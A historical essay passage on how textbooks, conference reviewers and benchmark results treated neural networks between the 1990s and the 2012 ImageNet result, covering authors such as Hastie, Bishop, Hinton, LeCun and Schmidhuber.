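Hastie and colleagues criticized the publicity around neural networks but went on to call the underlying approach powerful and very general. In 2001 they had thanked Hinton as one of the people who had greatly influenced their careers.

They also warned that there is "quite an art" in training a network, and ran small experiments to show what could go wrong. In one, the function to be learned was the sum of two S-shaped curves, so a network with two hidden units was the ideal model. They trained it on 100 examples from ten random starts, and two of the ten networks did no better than a straight-line fit. Larger networks overfitted, but stronger weight decay removed the problem at every size they tried, up to ten hidden units. In a second experiment, the function depended only on the distance from a central point in ten dimensions, which they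 considered about the hardest case for a neural network. The networks did worse than always guessing the average.

Some of their practical advice is still sound. They thought it better to have too many hidden units than too few, provided weight decay keeps the extra weights small, and they suggested averaging the predictions of several networks. Their advice on training differs from later practice. They wrote that backpropagation, by which they meant simple gradient descent, can be very slow and is usually not the method of choice. They preferred more elaborate methods that use the curvature of the error surface. Deep learning later succeeded mainly with variants of simple gradient descent, run on much faster computers.

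Their longest example is favourable to neural networks. It is LeCun's 1989 experiment on handwritten digits, which used 320 images for training and 160 for testing. A network with no hidden layer got 80 per cent of the test digits right, and one with 12 ordinary hidden units got 87 per cent. The best of LeCun's convolutional networks got 98.4 per cent. It had 5,194 connections but only 1,060 separate weights, because it reused the same filters across the image. That was about a third as many weights as the network with 12 ordinary hidden units had.

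Hastie and colleagues concluded that neural networks are "not a fully automatic tool", because this design had taken many person-years. They also gave the best published error rates on the larger MNIST collection, which were 0.8 per cent for an SVM, 0.8 per cent for a later convolutional network and 0.7 per cent for a boosted one. They regarded differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points as too small to matter.

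The second edition added a more surprising result, from a competition held by the NIPS conference in 2003. The competition had five classification problems, and the organisers had mixed useless measurements in with the real ones. Of the 75 groups that took part, 16 submitted final entries. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang were the clear winners, placing first on three problems and fifth and seventh on the other two. Their entries relied heavily on Bayesian neural networks with two hidden layers, of 20 and 8 units. They averaged the predictions of a few hundred sets of weights that fitted the data well.

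Hastie and colleagues wanted to know why this had worked, so they had the networks compared with other methods on the same five problems. A simple statistical test first discarded the least promising measurements. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best, and its average computing time.

| Method | Average rank | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 1.5 | 384 |
| Random forests | 2.7 | 1.9 |
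| Boosted trees | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Neural networks averaged over resampled data | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Boosted neural networks | 3.8 | 9.4 |

The Bayesian neural networks predicted best but took about 200 times as long as random forests, so a busy analyst might choose a random forest instead. On some of the problems the differences in error were within the range of chance, and SVMs were not in the comparison. Still, the 2009 edition reported that neural networks came first in both an open contest and the follow-up.

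### Bishop in 1995, 2006 and 2024

In his 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, Christopher Bishop described neural networks as a practical technology with successful applications in many fields. He wrote that success required "a principled, rather than ad hoc, approach", and he treated networks as statistical models rather than imitations of the brain.

In the preface to *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), Bishop wrote that over the previous ten years Bayesian methods had gone from a specialist niche to the mainstream, graphical models had become a general framework, and kernels had made a significant impact. He mentioned no comparable advance in neural networks. Microsoft Research, where he worked, advertised the book as the first machine learning textbook with comprehensive coverage of recent developments such as graphical models.

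Yet the neural network chapter came before the two chapters on kernels and was about as long as the two combined. Bishop opened it by comparing neural networks with SVMs, which build a boundary from functions centred on some of the training examples. He called the neural network the most successful model for pattern recognition among those that use a fixed number of functions and adjust their shape during training.

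Bishop thought the network's advantage was that it is often more compact than an SVM. Suppose an SVM for 784-pixel images keeps 500 support vectors. Classifying a new image means comparing it with all 500, which takes about 392,000 multiplications. A network with 100 hidden units needs about 78,500. The SVM also tends to grow with the training set, while the network's size stays fixed unless the user changes it. The drawback is that training a network, unlike training an SVM, is not a convex problem. Bishop thought this was often worth accepting when the finished model has to process new data quickly.

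Bishop wrote that people had exaggerated how closely many kinds of neural network resemble the brain, and that biological realism would impose "entirely unnecessary constraints" on practical work. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint two years later, but Bishop still recommended neural networks.

In 2024 Bishop and his son Hugh published *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*. Nearly all its chapters are about neural networks or the mathematics they need. It has one chapter on graphical models and none on SVMs. The 2006 chapters "Linear Models for Regression" and "Linear Models for Classification" have become chapters on "single-layer networks". The models are largely the same, but Bishop now presents them as a first step toward deep networks.

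Bishop's 1995 book was about neural networks, so it naturally covered them more than his general textbook of 2006 did. The difference may not mean that he thought less of them by then. His opinion of them seems to have changed less than his opinion of what else a student needed. He argued in 1995 that networks are statistical models, which implies that a general textbook should present them alongside other statistical models. He did not foresee in 2006 that neural networks would take over most of the subject.

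### The other textbooks

Duda, Hart and Stork gave neural networks about ten times as much space as SVMs, which got about six pages. Their book appeared just as many researchers were turning to SVMs, so the balance partly reflects the early 1990s. They listed many practical techniques for backpropagation, but advised readers to use one hidden layer unless the problem gave a specific reason for more. One layer can approximate any function, and they thought networks with several layers were more likely to get stuck in poor local minima.

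MacKay, who had worked on neural networks for years, devoted one part of his book to them and gave SVMs no chapter. He returned to his 1997 question of whether Gaussian processes could replace neural networks, and concluded that people had oversold the networks and underestimated the power of smoothing between examples. He did not expect Gaussian processes to discover features, but he suspected that the usual neural networks might not either, and wondered whether the field needed a fresh start.

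Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook had a chapter called "Learning in Neural and Belief Networks", but the 2003 edition gave neural networks only a section. In that edition's case study on handwritten digits, LeCun's convolutional network had an error rate of 0.9 per cent and a boosted version 0.7 per cent. An ordinary SVM had 1.1 per cent, and DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM, trained with shifted copies of the digits, did best. In 2009 Russell and Norvig called SVMs the most popular off-the-shelf method and an excellent first choice for anyone without special knowledge of the problem.

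The lack of discussion of neural networks in the two specialist books is weak evidence of skepticism, because Schölkopf and Smola were writing about kernels, and Koller and Friedman about graphical models. The books show that both rival approaches had enough theory to fill a long volume, but they don't show that the four writers had tested neural networks and rejected them.

### Ineffective, inconvenient or one tool among many

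A textbook could discourage readers from using neural networks by arguing that they predict badly, or that they predict well but are inconvenient to use. It could also present them as one tool among many, deserving no special attention from students.

None of the general textbooks supports the view that neural networks were ineffective. Hastie and colleagues rated their predictive power as good, and Russell and Norvig listed convolutional networks among the best methods for recognizing handwritten digits. MacKay came closest to that view with his doubt about features, but he still taught neural networks at length.

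Hastie and colleagues thought neural networks inconvenient because they needed tuning, took a long time to compute and gave results that were difficult to explain. Russell and Norvig implied something similar in 2009 when they recommended trying support vector machines first. Bishop treated neural networks as one tool among many, as did Duda, Hart and Stork.

Textbooks are imperfect evidence of what researchers believed. They take years to write, and teachers expect them to cover familiar methods, so a chapter can remain after enthusiasm for its subject has faded. Bishop and MacKay had both built their reputations partly on neural network research, and may have judged the method more favorably than a typical researcher did in 2006. Their chapters therefore don't show that neural networks were still popular. But an outsider would have read these chapters, whatever the fashion at conferences,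 and learned that neural networks were a working method with known faults.

Most of the books were about classifying examples and predicting numbers, so they had no reason to discuss whether a much larger network might one day hold a conversation. Their verdicts on neural networks, such as good predictive power on digits and poor handling of missing values, did not settle that question.

### Deep networks in the 2009 editions

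Bishop signed his textbook's preface in February 2006, a few months before Hinton's group published its full account of layer-wise pretraining, so he could hardly have covered that method. He did cover convolutional networks, in about two pages.

Hastie and colleagues finished their second edition in August 2008 and, with Hinton's help, included the new work. They explained restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) and contrastive divergence, and reported that a single RBM with 2,000 hidden units misclassified 1.9 per cent of the MNIST digits, compared with 1.25 per cent for Hinton's stack of three. But they put this in the chapter on undirected graphical models, more than 200 pages after the chapter on neural networks, so anyone who read only the neural networks chapter would have missed it. Koller and Friedman likewise explained contrastive divergence as a way to train graphical models.

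Russell and Norvig's book was the only one of these to survey the prospects of AI as a whole. In its closing chapter in 2009, they wrote that machine learning had made very little progress in building new, more abstract representations from raw inputs. For example, a program that has to recognise a classroom from pixels would do better to learn about desks first. They mentioned networks with many layers of hidden variables as a possible answer, and cited Hinton, Hawkins, and Bengio and LeCun. The passage takes up a few lines in a book of more than 1,000 pages.

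## How marginal neural networks were

Conference reviewers were harder on neural networks than textbook writers were. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have all described having papers rejected, and Bengio has recalled students who feared that nobody would hire them if they worked on neural networks. They told most of these stories after 2012, when neural networks had already succeeded, so records from the time and later publication counts are a useful check on them.

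### A remark about titles

The most quoted evidence comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003), which says that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor" in the previous five years. The paper reports that in 2000 the NIPS conference organisers pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (fast approximations often used with graphical models) correlated positively.

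All three worked at Microsoft, and John Platt had invented an algorithm that made SVMs much faster to train, so the remark did not come from people hostile to SVMs. But it is second-hand and includes no figures, and a correlation like this can arise without any prejudice. Suppose a committee accepts 40 per cent of papers from regulars, who know the conference well, and 20 per cent of the rest, whatever the topic. If regulars write 30 of 100 neural network papers and 200 of 300 other papers, the committee accepts 26 per cent of the neural network papers and 33 per cent of the others. Engineers from many fields were using neural networks around 2000, so a similar difference in who wrote the papers could account for part of the gap.

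Simard and colleagues also thought that engineers avoided convolutional networks because the networks were complicated to program, and that research had slowed because people believed training required "arcane black magic". Their own network was trained without momentum or weight decay and had the lowest error yet published on the MNIST digits. They presented it at a conference on document analysis.

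Some researchers also avoided the word "neural". *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about that year's meeting of the other leading machine learning conference, remarked that authors were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural" where they had been writing "deep learning". A search for "neural network" in titles from the late 2000s will therefore probably miss some of the most important work on neural networks.

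### Votes and word counts

*Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) describes how the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM) chose the ten most influential data mining algorithms in 2006. The organisers asked winners of the field's two main awards to nominate up to ten algorithms each, and dropped any nomination with fewer than 50 citations on Google Scholar. The award winners and the programme committees of three conferences then voted on the remaining 18. An open vote among 145 people at the meeting produced the same ten: three methods for building decision trees or combining simple classifiers (C4.5, CART and AdaBoost), SVMs, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, k-means, EM, Apriori and Google's PageRank.

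No neural network appears among the ten algorithms or the 18 candidates that ICDM published. The citation rule can hardly explain this, since naive Bayes qualified with an article that had 51 citations, and the 1986 article on backpropagation had thousands. Apparently none of the award winners thought neural networks belonged on the list, whereas Wu and colleagues called the SVM "a must try".

Still, data miners worked with shopping baskets, customer records and web links, for which, as Hastie and colleagues had explained, neural networks were inconvenient. The organisers also asked each nominator to cover different areas of data mining, which left less room for classifiers. Random forests are missing from the 18 too, although they came first in Caruana's 2008 comparison. The vote is good evidence that data miners considered neural networks unimportant, but much weaker evidence of what people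 who worked on images or speech thought.

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), written for MIT Technology Review, used a wider sample. Hao downloaded every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of papers, up to November 2018, and measured what share mentioned each method. Neural networks became dominant after 2012. Before that, they were in "steady competition" with Bayesian networks, SVMs, Markov methods and evolutionary algorithms.

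The same article says that neural networks "nearly died" before deep learning, and associates the 1990s with Bayesian networks and the 2000s with SVMs. Researchers usually tell this story, but it doesn't fit well with steady competition. The counts can't settle which account is right, because they cover only a small part of the work done in those years. Many machine learning researchers posted their papers in other sections of the archive or didn't post them there at all.

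*Neurons spike back*, a French citation study by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), is limited in a different way because it compares neural networks only with symbolic AI. It collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and followed the ratio of their academic influence over time. The search terms for neural networks included perceptrons, backpropagation and Boltzmann machines, while those for symbolic AI included expert systems, logic programming and theorem provers. A paper about SVMs or graphical models normally belongs to neither group. If citations of neural networks fell by half while those of symbolic AI fell by three quarters, the ratio would double, even though researchers were abandoning both for SVMs.

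Cardon and colleagues write that the symbolic camp long "mocked and ostracized" neural network researchers, which describes the 1960s and 1970s well. By 2000, however, the reviewers who preferred other methods were mostly statisticians and kernel researchers, who agreed with Hinton that machines should learn from data. *Topic Space Trajectories*, which dates the loss of interest to the mid-1990s, is the most useful of these counts here because it compares neural networks with the methods that actually competed with them.

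### Rejected papers

In a lecture in June 2019, after he, LeCun and Bengio had received the Turing Award, Hinton listed three rejections. In 2007, he said, the NIPS committee turned down a paper from his group because it had already accepted one paper on deep learning and thought two would be excessive. In 2009 a reviewer told Bengio that papers about neural networks had no place at ICML. In 2010 a reviewer for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, rejected a paper by LeCun that beat the best published results. The reviewer objected that the paper taught nothing about vision because the network had learned everything.

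The published programmes complicate these stories. NIPS 2007 included three papers with deep belief networks in their titles, from Toronto, Stanford and New York University, so the committee had no rule against a second such paper that year. Hinton himself co-wrote the Toronto paper. He may have been thinking of 2006, or of something one committee member said.

ICML 2009 published a paper by Bengio's group on training networks with easy examples first, and gave an award to Honglak Lee and colleagues for a convolutional deep belief network. Hinton and Bengio also helped organise a workshop there on learning features in layers, and its announcement referred to a "notable advance" in recent research. The reviewer may well have written what Hinton reported, but the conference as a whole did not follow that advice.

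Rejections are also hard to interpret because peer review is so unreliable. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* analyses a 2014 experiment in which the NIPS organisers had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those. If each had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on accepting about ten. A group that submitted four good papers a year would therefore have had many rejections over a decade, whatever its subject. To show prejudice, the group has to produce the reasons that reviewers gave.

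In early 2012, LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR on a convolutional network trained to label every pixel in a photograph as, for example, road, sky or building. The reviewers gave it low scores, and LeCun withdrew it in an angry letter to a programme chair. The letter soon circulated online. He wrote that the method was more accurate than all published ones on three standard data sets, and many times faster. It used no hand-designed features, and he was astonished that the reviewers counted this against it. He said he would stop submitting to vision conferences until he had a better than even chance of getting a reviewer who knew such methods and was not hostile to them. ICML accepted the paper a few months later.

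This is the best-documented case, and it involves more than bad luck with reviewers. Vision researchers had spent years designing features, and many thought a paper should explain something about images, which a network that learned its own features did not obviously do. But even here, neural networks were not completely excluded. LeCun acknowledged in the letter that senior committee members had rescued quite a few of his papers in earlier years, and in 2004 CVPR had published his experiment with photographs of toys. The 2012 conference he withdrew from also published a paper by Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber with "deep neural networks" in its title.

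### The meeting beside NIPS 2007

In 2007 supporters of deep networks proposed a workshop for NIPS. The organisers turned it down, and the supporters held their own meeting the afternoon before the official workshops began. The episode is now well known, and people have told it as the story of a rebel gathering that the establishment tried to prevent.

NIPS advertised the deep learning meeting on its website, on the same page as *Neuro-Thursday*, its morning of talks for neuroscientists. The meeting ran from 2:00 to 5:30 on Thursday, 6 December. It was free, and so was the bus that took people afterwards to the official workshops in Whistler. The announcement said that theory "strongly" suggested a need for deep architectures, and that the new algorithms were already beating the state of the art in certain areas.

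A blog post from the time, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, said there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. A reader commented that perhaps someone would say why the organisers had rejected the proposal, but nobody replied. Lack of space is a plausible reason, because other proposals had also been rejected. According to Marginally Interesting's *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008), a workshop on open-source software failed to get onto the programme in 2005, and many people came to Vancouver a day early for a satellite meeting instead. The organisers accepted that workshop the following year. By 2010, the official programme included a workshop on deep learning.

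LeCun spoke at one of the official workshops the next day. In his talk on convexity, he paraphrased the previous afternoon's discussion to an audience of kernel researchers. He also told them that other communities were less afraid of non-convex problems, and that speech and handwriting researchers used non-convex models because those "simply work better".

David Corfield, a philosopher who worked among kernel researchers in Tübingen, attended NIPS in December 2006. In *Back from NIPS 2006*, Corfield (2006) wrote that it had looked as though neural networks "had had their day", superseded by SVMs and Gaussian processes. But interest had recently revived, he added, because of a new way to train deep networks, which Bengio had described at the conference. Corfield had no stake in the outcome and was writing before 2012. He noticed both the decline and the revival, whereas later accounts tend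 to mention only the decline.

### The Canadian programme

Hinton persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004, and became its director. LeCun and Bengio were members. CIFAR holds regular meetings for researchers from different universities and does not run its own laboratories. The meetings mattered a great deal because members who had few allies at their own universities could discuss half-finished ideas with people who took them seriously.

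The programme always covered more than neural networks. CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) gives the schedule for its summer school in Toronto that August. Hinton taught restricted Boltzmann machines and Bengio spoke on "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", while Bruno Olshausen lectured on what scientists do and don't know about biological vision, Hugh Wilson on what happens when the two eyes see different images, and Yair Weiss on illusions of lightness. Presenting the work as research on perception probably made it easier to fund when neural networks had a poor reputation in computer science.

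In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Much of this is true, since all three were working on layer-wise pretraining or something close to it. But they also had other support. DARPA paid for LeCun's work on off-road robots in the middle of the decade, and opened a funding programme called Deep Learning in 2009. *Science*, which rejects most submissions, published an article by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov in July 2006 with "neural networks" in the title.

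In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hinton instead described these years mainly in terms of technique. He said that layer-wise pretraining, which his laboratory and those of Bengio and LeCun used from 2006 to 2011, had convinced people that deep networks could work. He compared the Boltzmann machine to an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction and is no longer needed afterward.

In a June 2025 interview for the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton said he had pushed neural networks for some 50 years when few people believed in them. He added that the best students who did believe in them came to him because so few good universities had groups in the subject. Fifty years overstates how long neural networks were unpopular, since it includes the boom of the late 1980s and the years since 2012.

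### Banks, search engines and engineering conferences

Large banks used neural networks even while they were out of fashion. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues described a cheque reader that was already processing several million cheques a day. It split the handwritten or printed amount into characters in several different ways, scored the pieces with a convolutional network, and chose the most plausible complete amount. Banks could save money with a machine that read about half the cheques and got no more than 1 per cent wrong. On business cheques with printed amounts, this one read 82 per cent correctly, passed 17 per cent to a human and got 1 per cent wrong.

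Credit card companies used neural networks too. In 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, which scores each transaction for fraud risk. Falcon was a standard product among large card issuers when the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac bought HNC in 2002.

Microsoft's search engine is a particularly good example because Chris Burges, who worked on its neural network, had written one of the most widely read introductions to SVMs. In 2005 he and his colleagues at Microsoft published a paper at ICML on RankNet, a neural network that gives each web page a score for a query. They trained it on pairs of pages for which people had judged one to be better. If the network gives two pages scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is better is σ(2 − 1), or 73 per cent. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights whenever that probability differs from the human judgment. Microsoft used the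 method in its web search.

Other companies did give up on neural networks. *The Rebirth of Neural Networks* recalls that Intel, Philips and others built special neural network chips during the hype of the 1990s. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that software running on them soon outperformed the special chips, and people came to think that neural networks had too few uses. Progress in machine learning theory also overshadowed neural networks, but the economics of computer chips would have been enough to end these projects.

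Neural networks also had their own conferences and journals. In July 2000, the same year as the remark about NIPS titles, researchers met in Como, Italy, for the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. dblp's *IJCNN 2000* (2000) catalogues several volumes of proceedings. Teuvo Kohonen, a Finnish pioneer of the subject, gave a plenary talk on organising massive document collections with a network that learns without labels. The journals *Neural Networks*, *Neurocomputing* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* kept appearing throughout the decade.

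Much of this work used small networks for particular problems in forecasting or control, and few leading machine learning researchers read it. It showed little about what much larger networks could do. Still, judged by the number of people working in it, the field was large and healthy. Neural networks lost the most standing among the few hundred people who decided what was interesting in machine learning and computer vision.

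### Schmidhuber's objection

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, worked on neural networks throughout the period, has objected for years to the story that three men and a Canadian institute rescued the field. In a long critique of the 2015 review in *Nature*, he accused LeCun, Bengio and Hinton of citing mainly one another. He complained that they referred only to their own laboratories when discussing the revival of 2006. He pointed to Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine, who had trained networks with many layers by the early 1970s, and to Sven Behnke in Germany, who published a book on a deep network for images in 2003.

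Schmidhuber's own group is the best example for his case. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter introduced LSTM, a network with internal memory and a later rival to Hawkins's model. In 2006 Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and others published a method at ICML that lets such a network learn to transcribe speech without labels marking when each sound begins. NIPS accepted their work on handwriting in 2007 and 2008. None of this work depended on CIFAR or layer-wise pretraining, and speech recognition on smartphones later relied on it heavily.

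Schmidhuber has an interest in the matter too, since his version of history gives his laboratory far more credit, but the publications he lists exist and anyone can check their dates. They considerably weaken the claim that the subject would have died without a few people in Toronto, Montreal and New York. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it was marginal, because a field can have a dozen scattered groups instead of three and still be unfashionable. Schmidhuber has complained that other researchers neglected his group's work.

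### How long the resistance lasted

Resistance to neural networks at the leading machine learning conferences seems to have been strongest between about 1998 and 2006. It weakened quickly after that, though individual reviewers could still be hostile. ICML had four sessions on neural networks in 2011, and *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* cautiously announced a comeback. ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists three by Hinton at ICML in the summer of 2012. Machine learning researchers had therefore begun to change their minds before the ImageNet result that autumn.

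Neural networks took longer to gain acceptance at vision conferences, as LeCun's letter shows. Vision researchers also had the most to lose, because many of them designed features by hand, and a network that learned its own features threatened to replace that work. Within about three years of the ImageNet result, researchers had trouble publishing at CVPR unless they compared their method with a convolutional network.

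## What could be seen before 2012

Before the 2012 ImageNet contest, neural networks had regained some respect at machine learning conferences because they were beating other methods on a growing number of tasks. Most of these results appeared after 7 December 2008, when Yudkowsky posted *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. The table lists the main results, with the percentage of test cases each method got wrong.

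| Date | Task | Neural network | Best rival | Public by 7 December 2008? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 0.8 (SVM) | Yes |
| 2003 | Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 0.56 (SVM) | Yes |
| 2006 | Digits, using no knowledge of images | 1.25 | 1.4 (SVM) | Yes |
| 2007 | Film ratings | Slightly better | Matrix factorization | Yes |
| July 2008 | Who did what in a sentence | About 14 | 16 to 17 (SVM) | Yes |
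| December 2008 | Handwritten Arabic | 8.6 | 12.8 (hidden Markov model) | No, by days |
| December 2009 | Speech sounds | 23.0 | 24.4 (combined classifiers) | No |
| March 2010 | Handwritten digits | 0.35 | 0.52 (nearest neighbours) | No |
| August 2011 | Traffic signs | 0.54 | 3.86 (random forest) | No |
| August 2011 | Words in phone calls | 18.5 | 27.4 (hidden Markov model) | No |
| October 2012 | ImageNet photographs | 15.3 | 26.2 (hand-designed features) | No |

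### Digits, films and sentences

LeCun, Cortes and Burges published a running list of error rates on handwritten digits in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, so outsiders could easily follow the competition. The test set has 10,000 digits. DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM got 56 wrong in 2002, and a year later the convolutional network from Microsoft got 40 wrong. Progress then almost stopped, with the best network of 2006 making 39 errors. In 2007 a method that compared each digit with stored examples, allowing for some stretching, made 52. People make about 20, so a reader of the list in 2008 would have seen several methods with similar error rates and little room left to improve.

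The list also included a result that was awkward for the argument about learned features. A large convolutional network from 2007 that used random features got 0.89 per cent of the digits wrong, compared with 0.95 per cent for LeCun's fully trained network from 1998. Learning the features from unlabelled digits reduced the error to 0.62 per cent, so learning evidently helped, but the digits were too easy to show how much.

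Hinton's 2006 deep belief network made 125 errors, against 140 for the best SVM, on a version of the test that allows no knowledge of images, so shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference. The gap of 15 is close to a tie, because chance would typically produce a gap of about √(125 + 140), or 16, if the two sets of errors are independent. Hinton, Osindero and Teh also reported that the network had made 139 errors before they retrained it on all 60,000 training digits.

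In 2005 Hinton had described the result only as "quite close" to the best SVMs, which got 1.0 or 1.1 per cent wrong. According to LeCun and colleagues' list, those SVMs worked on digits that a program had already straightened. The comparison published in 2006 was therefore fairer to the network, though still weak evidence that the network was better.

News of this work was reaching people outside the field. In December 2007 the blog post *Geoffrey Hinton on the next generation of NNets* recommended a talk Hinton had given at Google. The blogger had lost all interest in neural networks out of frustration in the mid-1990s, but thought the talk was well worth an hour.

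Film ratings were a bigger problem than digits. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software, and released more than 100 million ratings for training. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering*, Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton used a separate restricted Boltzmann machine for each customer, with visible units only for the films the customer had rated and weights shared across all the machines.

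On Netflix's film ratings, a Boltzmann machine did slightly better than carefully tuned matrix factorization, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from the inner product of the two lists. A blend of several models of both kinds beat Netflix's software by well over 6 per cent. This was evidence that neural networks could use a lot of data, but not that depth helped, because the Boltzmann machine had only one hidden layer. The team that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 blended hundreds of predictors, so the win was not credited to any single method.

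The 2008 result that most resembles today's AI is in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*. Collobert and Weston (2008) trained one convolutional network on several tasks at once, such as finding names and working out who did what to whom. They also trained it on about 631 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia. They took fragments of the text, replaced the middle word with a random one, and trained the network to score the original higher than the altered version.

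Collobert and Weston presented a neural network for language at ICML five months before Yudkowsky's December post. It represented each word as a list of numbers, which training adjusted, and words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. The words closest to "France" included "Spain" and "Italy". Sharing these lists with the labelled tasks improved the results, and the network beat a system built from SVMs and hand-designed grammatical features at identifying who did what in a sentence.

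An outsider who had collected all of this by then could have concluded that neural networks were competitive again in several quite different fields. The results were a good reason to keep following the work, although the margins were small and predicting that such networks would lead to general intelligence would have gone far beyond the evidence.

### Graphics processors

Graphics processors removed the main obstacle to training larger networks. They were designed for video games, where drawing a frame means doing the same small calculation for a great many pixels, so they have hundreds of simple cores that work in parallel. A neural network can use these cores well. A layer with 784 inputs and 2,500 units takes 1.96 million multiplications per image, none of which depends on another's result. Until 2007 programmers had to write such work as graphics operations, but that year the chip maker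 Nvidia released a general programming language for its cards.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used one of these cards to train a restricted Boltzmann machine with 45 million weights. The card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor needed more than a day. Moving data on and off a card was the hard part, and in one test it took up 99.5 per cent of the 20 milliseconds needed to multiply two large matrices. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches. They could train a deep belief network with 100 million weights in about a day, whereas those they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

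The following year, Schmidhuber's laboratory showed that the extra speed could also improve accuracy. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain backpropagation, S-shaped units and fully connected layers, without pretraining or convolution. They stretched and rotated the training digits differently on every pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and got 35 digits wrong, fewer than any earlier method.

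Training this network took 114.5 hours. The graphics card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, on which the same training would have taken around half a year. That helps explain why nobody had published such an experiment. Cireşan and colleagues showed that, for digits at least, longer training and a constant supply of altered examples could make up for the random starting weights that had held back the deep networks in Montreal. Adding layers did not always improve accuracy, since a network with nine hidden layers got 44 digits wrong.

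Both groups used the same model of card, which Nvidia had begun selling in mid-2008. Someone could have run the digit experiment while Yudkowsky was writing his posts about neural networks, but the published evidence came more than a year later. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at the same laboratory reduced the error to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks. They remarked that the last substantial improvement by anyone else was seven years old.

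### Handwriting, speech and traffic signs

Graves and Schmidhuber presented an LSTM network that read handwritten Arabic place names at the NIPS conference that opened on 8 December 2008, days after Yudkowsky's posts. Jed Harris, the commenter who urged Yudkowsky to read recent NIPS papers, noted that those from 2008 were not online yet. The network was 91.4 per cent accurate, although neither researcher knew any Arabic. The winner of a 2007 contest on the same data had reached 87.2 per cent with a hidden Markov model, which treats writing or speech as a chain of unseen states, such as letters, that each produce part of the signal. In July 2009 Graves's networks won three handwriting contests, in Arabic, French and Farsi.

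Speech researchers changed their minds earlier than vision researchers. At a NIPS workshop in December 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported a pretrained deep network for recognising phones, the individual sounds of speech, in recorded sentences. Its error rate was 23.0 per cent, against 24.4 per cent for the best earlier system. That was a small improvement on a small test, but Dahl and Mohamed then took the method to Microsoft, which had far more data.

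In August 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft published results on recorded telephone conversations, which are much harder to transcribe than sentences read aloud. They kept the hidden Markov model and used a deep network to replace only the part that scores how well a slice of sound fits each possible speech sound. After training on 309 hours of speech, the old system got 27.4 per cent of words wrong and the new one 18.5 per cent. An elaborate version of the old system needed about 2,000 hours of speech to do as well. The deep network had cut errors by a third, far more than the few per cent the field was used to, and Google and IBM soon reported similar results.

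The traffic-sign contest was also in August 2011. Programs had to sort photographs of German road signs into 43 types. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber won, getting 0.54 per cent of the signs wrong. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports the same error rate for their method of averaging the answers of 25 convolutional networks. People made about twice as many mistakes. A network from LeCun's group came second among the programs, with 1.69 per cent wrong.

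Cireşan and colleagues reported similar gains on other images in February 2012, eight months before the ImageNet result. On a set of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, their error rate was 6.5 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, they reduced the error rate from 18.5 to 11.2 per cent.

### Contests that SVMs kept winning

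Vision researchers had good reason to be unimpressed by these results until 2012. Their main contest, PASCAL, ran every year from 2005 and tested how well programs could recognise objects such as cars, cats and chairs in ordinary photographs. The leading entries combined hand-designed features with an SVM, and no neural network came close to winning. In 2007 the organisers supplied about 5,000 labelled photographs for 20 kinds of object, too few to train a large network from scratch.

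In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and others also tried a convolutional network on ordinary photographs. It classified about 65 per cent of the images in Caltech-101 correctly, roughly the level that SVMs had reached three years earlier. Cireşan's networks did far better than their rivals, but mostly on characters and signs. The images they classified were no larger than 48 by 48 pixels and usually showed one object that filled the frame. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that neural networks were good at reading symbols but poor at understanding scenes.

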